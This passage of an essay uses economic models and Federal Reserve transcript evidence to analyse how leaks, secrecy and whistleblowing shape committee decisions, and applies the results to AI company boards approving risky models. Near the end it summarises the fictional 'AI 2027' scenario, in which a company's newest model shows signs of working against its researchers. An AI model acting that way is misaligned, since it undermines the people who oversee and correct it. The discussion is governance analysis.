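In the high-quality scenario, the working paper's measure of public welfare was 4.49 under secrecy, 1.74 under the threat of leaks and 1.29 under transparency. Welfare was significantly higher under secrecy than under either alternative, and the other two did not differ significantly. In the low-quality scenario, the figures were 0.44, 0.07 and −0.25, with no significant differences. These figures exclude the advisers' losses from leaks. Including those losses lowers welfare under the threat of leaks to 0.19 in the high-quality scenario and −1.61 in the low-quality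 one.

### When the whole committee gains from doing harm

Fehrler and Hahn study leaks of deliberations that are meant to influence a decision, which they distinguish from whistleblowing, so their results don't show that whistleblowing makes committees worse. Their model also leaves out committees that want to commit misconduct, where whistleblowing is most useful. Every expert and both decision-makers lose 27 points from a harmful agreement, so anyone who discovers one wants to stop it, and there is no misconduct for the threat of leaks to prevent.

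Some committees do have something to gain. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Niall Hughes recall that football fans called for more openness after FIFA's executive committee awarded the 2022 World Cup to Qatar amid allegations of bribery. A company's directors could likewise profit from hiding a failed safety test if the news would lower the value of their shares.

A small change to the model covers such cases. Suppose each of the three groups still loses 27 points from a harmful agreement, but the three experts and two decision-makers each receive a private benefit of 5, such as a bonus. Everything else stays as in the high-quality scenario. The experts and decision-makers are so few that their private gains hardly affect the public's total.

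Under secrecy, the committee now approves every agreement, since nobody who discovers a harmful one wants to stop it. The average group can expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 27, or −1.4 points. The result would be the same if the committee signed every agreement without examining it, so its expertise does not benefit the public.

Allowing leaks doesn't help if all the members are selfish. The decision-makers also profit from the harmful agreement, so a leak could stop it only by reaching an outsider with the power to block it, such as a regulator. An expert who leaked would lose her private benefit of 5 and incur the leaking cost of 2, so V + W in the insider's inequality would have to exceed 7 even if she were sure of success. If no expert values the public's safety that much and nobody offers a reward, every harmful agreement still passes, while the threat of leaks still blocks half of the good ones.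 The average result falls to −3.4 points.

The verdict can reverse if one member has a conscience. Suppose the public-sector expert may be willing to report a harmful agreement to the regulator if she knows about it, and otherwise votes as before. Under secrecy, her colleagues outvote her. If she can go to the regulator, they may drop the agreement as soon as she objects, and again there is no leak. If they go ahead, she reports it and the regulator stops it.

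Let x be the share of harmful agreements that she stops in one of these ways. The average result under the threat of leaks is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 5 − 0.2 × 27 × (1 − x) = 5.4x − 3.4

This is better than the −1.4 points under secrecy if x is greater than 2 ÷ 5.4, or about 37 per cent. The 2 is what the public loses when good agreements fail, and the 5.4 is the expected harm from bad ones.

If the public-sector expert always knows when an agreement is harmful, a 37 per cent chance that she is willing to report it is enough. If she has to find out for herself, she knows only half the time, so that chance must be about 74 per cent. Her colleagues have an obvious reason not to tell her. Their silence prevents self-interested vetoes of good agreements, but it also makes harmful agreements less likely to be reported.

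The severity of the harm matters even more. If each group lost 270 points from a harmful agreement instead of 27, the threat of leaks would be worthwhile if it stopped more than about 4 per cent of such agreements. If only one agreement in 50 were harmful and the loss stayed at 27, the expected harm would be about half a point, while the expected loss from the status quo bias would be nearly 2.5 points. Even a threat that stopped every harmful agreement would then do more damage than good. Secrecy is probably better for a committee that approves routine spending. But when a committee decides whether to release a model that could cause a catastrophe, a fairly small chance of stopping a bad decision could justify the loss of many good ones.

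This variant has only one possible whistleblower, and she is always believed. If regulators disbelieved or failed to act on half of her reports, she would have to be twice as likely to report for the deterrent to be equally strong.

### Whether visible votes restrain biased members

A leak can also reveal how each member voted, and members who care about their reputations may vote differently if they expect one. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) models a committee in which competent members know the right answer and incompetent ones have no information about it. Each member has a favourite option, which benefits her whether or not it is right. She also wants the committee to be right, and she wants an outside evaluator to think that she is competent and voted correctly.

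When votes are public, a competent member has a reason to vote for the right answer over the option she favours. An incompetent member would do best to abstain and leave the decision to those who know, but she has a reason to vote anyway because abstaining looks like ignorance. Mattozzi and Nakaguma conclude that public voting leads to better decisions than secret voting when members have a lot to gain from the options they favour, and to worse decisions when they have little to gain.

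Their laboratory results support this. When the private gain was large, informed subjects voted correctly significantly more often in public than in secret. When it was small, uninformed subjects abstained significantly more often in secret. A considerable fraction of informed subjects also voted correctly despite large incentives not to. Mattozzi and Nakaguma think this may reflect psychological discomfort with doing the wrong thing. This finding gives a modest reason to hope that a self-interested committee will contain at least one person like the public-sector expert in the variant.

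In this model, the evaluator always learns afterwards which decision was right. That assumption is reasonable for a forecast of next year's inflation but much less so for a decision to release a risky AI system. If no disaster follows, outsiders can't tell whether the committee judged the risk correctly or was lucky. Members would then have less reason to fear that a leaked vote would make them look incompetent.

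Other models suggest that the harm from transparency in Fehrler and Hahn's model depends heavily on the two vetoes. *Persuasion and transparency* (Gradwohl and Feddersen, 2018) studies a committee whose members want the same thing and advise a single decision-maker. If the decision-maker's aims differ much from theirs, making the members' actions visible stops them from providing any useful information. But transparency helps if they can prove what they know. Fehrler and Hahn's experts can also prove what they know, but some keep good news quiet because they expect a veto.

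Feddersen and Gradwohl's *Decentralized Advice* shows that adding a second decision-maker can also make openness useful. In their example, experts advise two cities on whether to build solar power plants. One city's manager is cautious and will build only if the plant is at least 75 per cent likely to be cost-effective. The other city's manager is keen and needs only a 25 per cent likelihood. The experts would build at 50 per cent.

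If the experts advised only the cautious manager and he could see their votes, one expert's vote would change his mind only if many others had voted yes. Each expert would therefore ignore her own doubts and vote yes, so he would learn nothing from the votes. If the keen manager also sees the votes, a no vote can matter too, because it might stop him from building a plant that is probably a mistake. Each expert may then do best to vote honestly. Unlike Fehrler and Hahn's decision-makers, the managers decide separately, so neither can veto the other's plant.

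If the experts are well informed, they prefer to keep their votes secret, even though both managers would benefit from seeing them. So a committee's wish for confidentiality is poor evidence that confidentiality helps the people the committee advises.

Openness also has some support outside the laboratory. Iaryczower, Lopez-Moctezuma and Moscariello (2025), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, estimate that transparency improves welfare for the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. A random chance of exposure may also help, since Ghosh and Roy find that experts who care about their careers can all vote honestly only if their votes sometimes leak, the committee requires unanimity, and the evidence available beforehand isn't too one-sided.

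### Protecting reports of harm without protecting every leak

The choice isn't only between full secrecy and letting members leak anything. The status quo bias arises because leaking costs the manufacturing expert 2 points and saves her 5. If leaking a beneficial agreement cost her more than 5, she would no longer do it, and her colleagues could again discuss good news freely. If the public-sector expert could still safely report a harmful agreement to the regulator, the average result in the variant would be

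0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 27 × (1 − x) = 5.4x − 1.4

This is better than secrecy whenever x is above zero. The table compares the average results, in points per group.

| Share of harmful agreements stopped (x) | Secrecy | Members can leak anything | Members can safely report only harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| 37% | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | −1.4 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| All | −1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

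Whistleblower laws draw roughly this line when they protect reports of danger or lawbreaking but let an organisation discipline someone who reveals an ordinary policy dispute. The line is harder to enforce than it appears in the table. An organisation can punish a leaker only if it knows who leaked, and leaks are anonymous in Fehrler and Hahn's model. A member who wants to block a good plan for selfish reasons can also describe it as dangerous.

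The model avoids the second problem by assuming that an expert can prove what kind of agreement it is. When directors disagree about an AI launch, often neither side can prove whether the system is safe. If a director who opposes the launch tells a newspaper, everyone with a reason to stop it learns of her objection at once, even if the objection is unsound. If she tells a regulator in confidence, its staff can examine the test results privately and drop the matter if the danger isn't real. Her colleagues would then have less to fear from discussing a good plan in front of her, provided they trust the regulator to keep a secret.

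## What boards and oversight committees do when they expect disclosure

The best evidence of how a real committee reacts to exposure comes from the US Federal Reserve. Members of its rate-setting committee spoke for years believing their words were private, then learned that the public would read them.

The Federal Open Market Committee has seven governors and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and had kept typed transcripts. Members thought that only the minutes survived, and most did not learn of the transcripts until October 1993, when a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy was demanding more openness (Hansen, McMahon and Prat 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*). The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts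 after a five-year delay, and from then on members assumed that new ones would be published the same way.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

### Dissent after 1993

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested whether members became less willing to disagree. According to Iaryczower and colleagues, members dissented less from the chairman's proposals in discussion once they knew about the transcripts. In the paper's 2004 version, Meade and Stasavage report that the change affected opinions on both interest rates and the "bias", the committee's signal about its likely next move.

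*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) counts dissents among voting members in 32 meetings before the change and 32 after it. The figures for regional presidents are the paper's totals minus the governors' dissents.

| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors who disagreed in discussion | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Regional presidents who disagreed in discussion | 31 | 22 | −29% |
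| Governors who voted against | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Regional presidents who voted against | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Overall, members voiced disagreement in about 15 per cent of their opinions before the change and 8 per cent after it. Members don't seem to have disagreed less because the decisions were easier. The committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one, and seven of the later changes were increases, some of them unpopular with the Clinton administration.

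But President Clinton also appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, and a comparison of two periods can't separate their influence from that of the transcripts. Publication also didn't permanently discourage all members from dissenting. According to Lacker (2024), dissents by governors almost disappeared in the late 1990s, but regional presidents dissented frequently again during and after the recession of 2007–09.

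### Better preparation and less conversation

Hansen and colleagues used software to analyse what members said in the meetings, not how they voted. In the policy part of the meeting, the average member spoke 30 per cent more words after the change and used 45 per cent more numbers, but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members had apparently begun to read out prepared speeches instead of arguing with one another. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may explain some of the fall in short remarks.

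To get around this problem, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newer members have more to gain from impressing outsiders, so publicity should affect them more. They reacted differently in the two halves of the meeting.

The first half of each meeting covers the state of the economy, and members prepare for it over several weeks. After the change, a newer member cited about four more numbers per meeting (the average had been about eight) and raised a wider range of subjects, relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. Hansen and colleagues call this effect discipline, meaning that people prepare more when they expect an audience. In the second half, the chairman proposes a policy and others react, and here the effect was conformity. The newer member made about 1.6 fewer statements, asked half a question fewer and kept closer to the subjects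 that colleagues raised. The estimated chance that she would voice no disagreement rose by about three percentage points.

To compare the effects of discipline and conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured influence with a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. After the change, the subjects that newer members raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, including Greenspan, would discuss at the next meeting. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as important as conformity.

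That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. A member can put a subject on the agenda and still be wrong about it. When Hansen and colleagues tested October 1990 as a false date for the change, they found a similar rise in newer members' use of numbers, although it was too imprecise to be statistically significant. When they used Meade and Stasavage's own record of voiced dissent, newer members did not differ significantly from veterans. The evidence that newer members withdrew from the conversation is stronger.

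Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that openness improved the members' recommendations overall, with more correct ones in recessions but fewer in booms. In their account, members who instinctively favour low or high rates suppress that instinct to look competent and unbiased. But the estimate makes the simplifying assumption that the right policy is expansion in a recession and restraint in a boom.

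A leak exposes a committee differently from the Fed's transcripts, which are nearly complete and which members know will be published after five years. A leak may come the next morning and contain one damaging sentence. Members who fear leaks have the same reason to keep quiet as Fed members do, but less reason to prepare a careful argument, since nobody may ever read it.

### The united front and the meeting before the meeting

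Committee members have a reason to hide their disagreements, even when they lose the argument. Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, explain why with a model in which competent experts always read the evidence correctly and incompetent ones guess. Suppose outsiders think each of two experts is 50 per cent likely to be competent. If outsiders see the experts disagree, they know at least one is incompetent, and their estimate for each falls to 33 per cent. If they see the experts agree, it rises to 60 per cent.

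The desire to look competent can also distort the decision. If a project needs both experts' support, approving it shows that they agreed, so the estimate of their competence is 60 per cent. Rejecting it may conceal a disagreement, so the estimate is only about 45 per cent. Two experts who disagree in private may therefore approve a project even when their combined evidence suggests they should reject it. This bias towards change is the opposite of the status quo bias that Fehrler and Hahn found among committees whose members had conflicting interests.

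Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested this in a laboratory. Evaluators gave higher ratings to committees that chose the risky project. But members who were paid according to their ratings approved bad projects no more often than members who were not. Committees therefore seem to earn better ratings by taking risks, but the evidence that they take risks for that reason is weak.

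Visser and Swank's historical example is President Kennedy's approval of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Several advisers had serious doubts but didn't voice them. One of them, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, later admitted that he hesitated because others might think it presumptuous for a college professor to contradict the heads of great institutions.

If outsiders can watch the official meeting, committee members can settle their differences before it starts. In the model by Swank and colleagues, a pre-meeting that everyone attends restores secrecy. If only some members attend, outsiders learn a little about the views of the two groups, but the attendees form a position without hearing from everyone. The public is usually worse off than if the committee had met in secret, although it can be better off when members care a great deal about their reputations.

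Greenspan predicted that publication would lead to one-on-one talks before meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that the chairman visited governors individually before meetings. Greenspan later replaced these visits with a discussion at the governors' Monday meeting, which Meyer called "a much truer give-and-take" than the official one. The regional presidents did not take part. This fits the table, in which open dissent fell far more among governors than among presidents.

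Meyer's account doesn't prove that the transcripts caused the private talks, because he joined after 1993 and could not describe what happened before. The chair's power may matter more than publicity. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's united front to its internal dynamics, above all the chair's unusual influence.

### Which adaptations are improvements

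A board that expects disclosure can write less down, settle matters before meetings, invite fewer people to them, record dissent, commission an outside review, or choose a course it could defend in public.

Writing less down is usually a bad response to expected disclosure. It gives a thief or a leaker less to take, but it also leaves later directors and investigators unable to tell what the board knew. A board has good reason to leave out technical details that would help someone copy a dangerous model, but that reason doesn't justify leaving out the fact that the model failed a test.

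A private discussion before the formal meeting can be useful, since people test half-formed ideas more freely without an audience. It becomes harmful when a chief executive speaks to directors one at a time, because each director may then think they are the only one with doubts. A board can avoid this by inviting every director to the informal discussion.

Reducing attendance makes a leak less likely, but it also makes the committee easier to influence. In Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), *A Capture Theory of Committees*, an outsider who wants a project approved can offer members money, future jobs or other favours. Approval must be unanimous, so the outsider has to win over everyone. In the simplest version, where all members are equally corruptible, the outsider gives up once the committee has at least

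μv ÷ S

members. Here v is what approval is worth to the outsider, S is the largest benefit or harm the project could bring to the public, and μ is how readily members trade the public interest for a favour. If the result is 4.5, a committee of five is too expensive to capture, and cutting it to three makes capture worthwhile again. The extra members protect the public even if they add no information. Executives who influence directors' fees or reappointment have similar means of persuasion, so a board worried about theft should exclude observers with no role in the decision before it excludes sceptical directors.

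Recording dissent is a clear improvement, because formal votes hide so much of it. Meade (2005) cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s that found a dissent rate of 40 per cent in private conference and 9 per cent in official decisions. The Fed's experience suggests that a board could keep a record without stifling debate by talking freely without a transcript, then letting any director file a written dissent with her reasons and evidence. The dissent could stay confidential unless a regulator asked for it, so a director who turned out to be right could prove it without leaking anything.

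Directors who vote yes should explain their votes too. Name-Correa and Yildirim find that requiring members to justify an approval, for example with a detailed report, makes capture more expensive. In Renes and Visser's experiment, evaluators learned considerably more about members' ability when they saw the members' statements as well as the decision.

An outside review helps if the reviewer can examine the central question and the board can't suppress the findings. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman without a detailed public explanation, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, but OpenAI published only a summary, so the public could not check how the reviewers had reached their conclusion.

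### When outside pressure helps, and when it is too strong

The most valuable thing a board can do when it expects disclosure is abandon a plan it could not defend. But the decision that attracts the least blame may not be the best one. *Social Pressure, Transparency, and Voting in Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2019) shows that fear of blame improves a committee's decisions up to a point, then makes them worse.

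In their model, each expert judges one aspect of a project and cares only about that aspect. Suppose two experts must both approve the project, and each aspect is equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1. Left alone, each expert votes yes if her own aspect is above zero, and the public's expected gain is 0.125. It would rise to about 0.148 if each expert also accepted losses of up to 1/3 on her own aspect, because a larger gain on the other aspect often outweighs them.

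Now suppose that votes are public, and that somebody who wants the project blames anyone who votes no. If the blame costs an expert b, she votes yes when

φs > −b

where s is the value of her aspect and φ is the chance that the other expert votes yes. When b is about 0.22, both experts use the ideal cutoff of −1/3. When b is above 0.5, the public does worse than with no pressure at all. When b reaches 1, the experts approve everything and the committee is useless. An organisation should therefore make votes public when members fear blame too little and keep them secret when they fear it too much.

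The pressure in this model corrects a committee that rejects too many projects. A chief executive who blames directors for delaying a launch exerts the same kind of pressure, which would lead a committee that already approves too many projects to approve even more. That committee needs pressure from people who would blame it for approving a dangerous AI system. The effect on a committee therefore depends on who would read a leaked vote, as well as on whether the vote might leak.

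### Decisions that changed after disclosure

AI companies don't publish transcripts of their board meetings, so outsiders can't repeat the Fed studies on them. Outsiders can only look at decisions that changed after a disclosure and ask whether the disclosure caused the change.

The effect of disclosure is clearest when a company reverses the exact policy that people exposed, as OpenAI did with its exit terms in 2024. Anthropic's draft federal AI bill is another strong case. According to Wiblin, after the text leaked and critics attacked it, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws, and Dario Amodei conceded it could have handled the matter better. The leak almost certainly caused the promise, but the promise was narrow when Wiblin wrote. States could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have kill switches, but they still could not halt training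 themselves.

OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 are a weaker case. They came six weeks after the company dismissed three safety researchers and less than three weeks after members of Congress demanded an explanation. But two days before the dismissals, OpenAI had already promised in the White House accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Public anger may have affected the timing or terms of the agreements, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

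It is hardest to document cases where a board drops a plan because it expects a leak. A director's later testimony or a written dissent might reveal one, which is another reason to keep dissents on file.

### Why the default matters for AI boards

Suppose a safety committee of six splits three to three over a model that might help people make biological weapons. If releasing the model requires a majority, the tie keeps it inside the company. If the model is already on sale and withdrawing it requires a majority, the same tie keeps it on sale, even though the members have the same evidence and opinions.

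A status quo bias works in the same way. In Fehrler and Hahn's main example, the threat of leaks halved the number of good proposals that passed. If the proposal is to release a useful product, the public waits longer for it. If the proposal is to withdraw a model that harms the public but earns money for one part of the company, executives there have a reason to leak the plan and rally opposition, so the threat of leaks can keep a dangerous model in use.

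At OpenAI, management decides whether to launch, and the board can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also delay a launch, but the launch goes ahead if the committee's members are undecided or nobody tells them about a problem. Status quo bias would therefore make the committee less likely to intervene. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a deployment before it goes ahead. That is a better default, although it gives little protection if the officer favours the launch.

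Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The trust can respond to a bad decision by changing who sits on the board. This is too slow to stop a launch next week, but it gives directors a reason to prepare a justification the trustees would accept. The trustees can use that power well only if they learn what the directors knew, so dissenting directors should be free to explain their dissent to them in writing.

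The voluntary White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for a board committee at each company. A committee that must approve a dangerous model before release would be a much stronger check than one that receives a report afterwards, even if both had the same members.

Laws also set defaults. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, training would continue unless the Commerce Secretary persuaded a federal court in Washington that there was an imminent risk and that nothing less restrictive than a halt would work. A halt order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. Wiblin acknowledges that Anthropic had grounds to fear giving broad discretion to an administration that had been hostile to it. Even so, any delay or doubt on the government's side would favour the developer.

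A board could reverse this default by making its approvals expire. It might allow a high-risk model to operate for 90 days, after which the company would have to switch it off unless a majority renewed permission. A deadlock would then stop the model. But a small group could also block a safe and useful model, so this rule suits only models whose failure could be catastrophic.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, researchers at an AI company find signs that its newest model is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government puts its own officials on an oversight committee alongside the company's leaders. The committee must decide whether to keep using the model while the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is close behind.

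The story then splits into two endings, one in which the committee continues with the model and one in which it slows down to investigate. The leak comes before both, so in the scenario exposure gives outsiders a vote but doesn't determine how they use it. Because the company already uses the model internally, it will continue unless a majority votes to stop.
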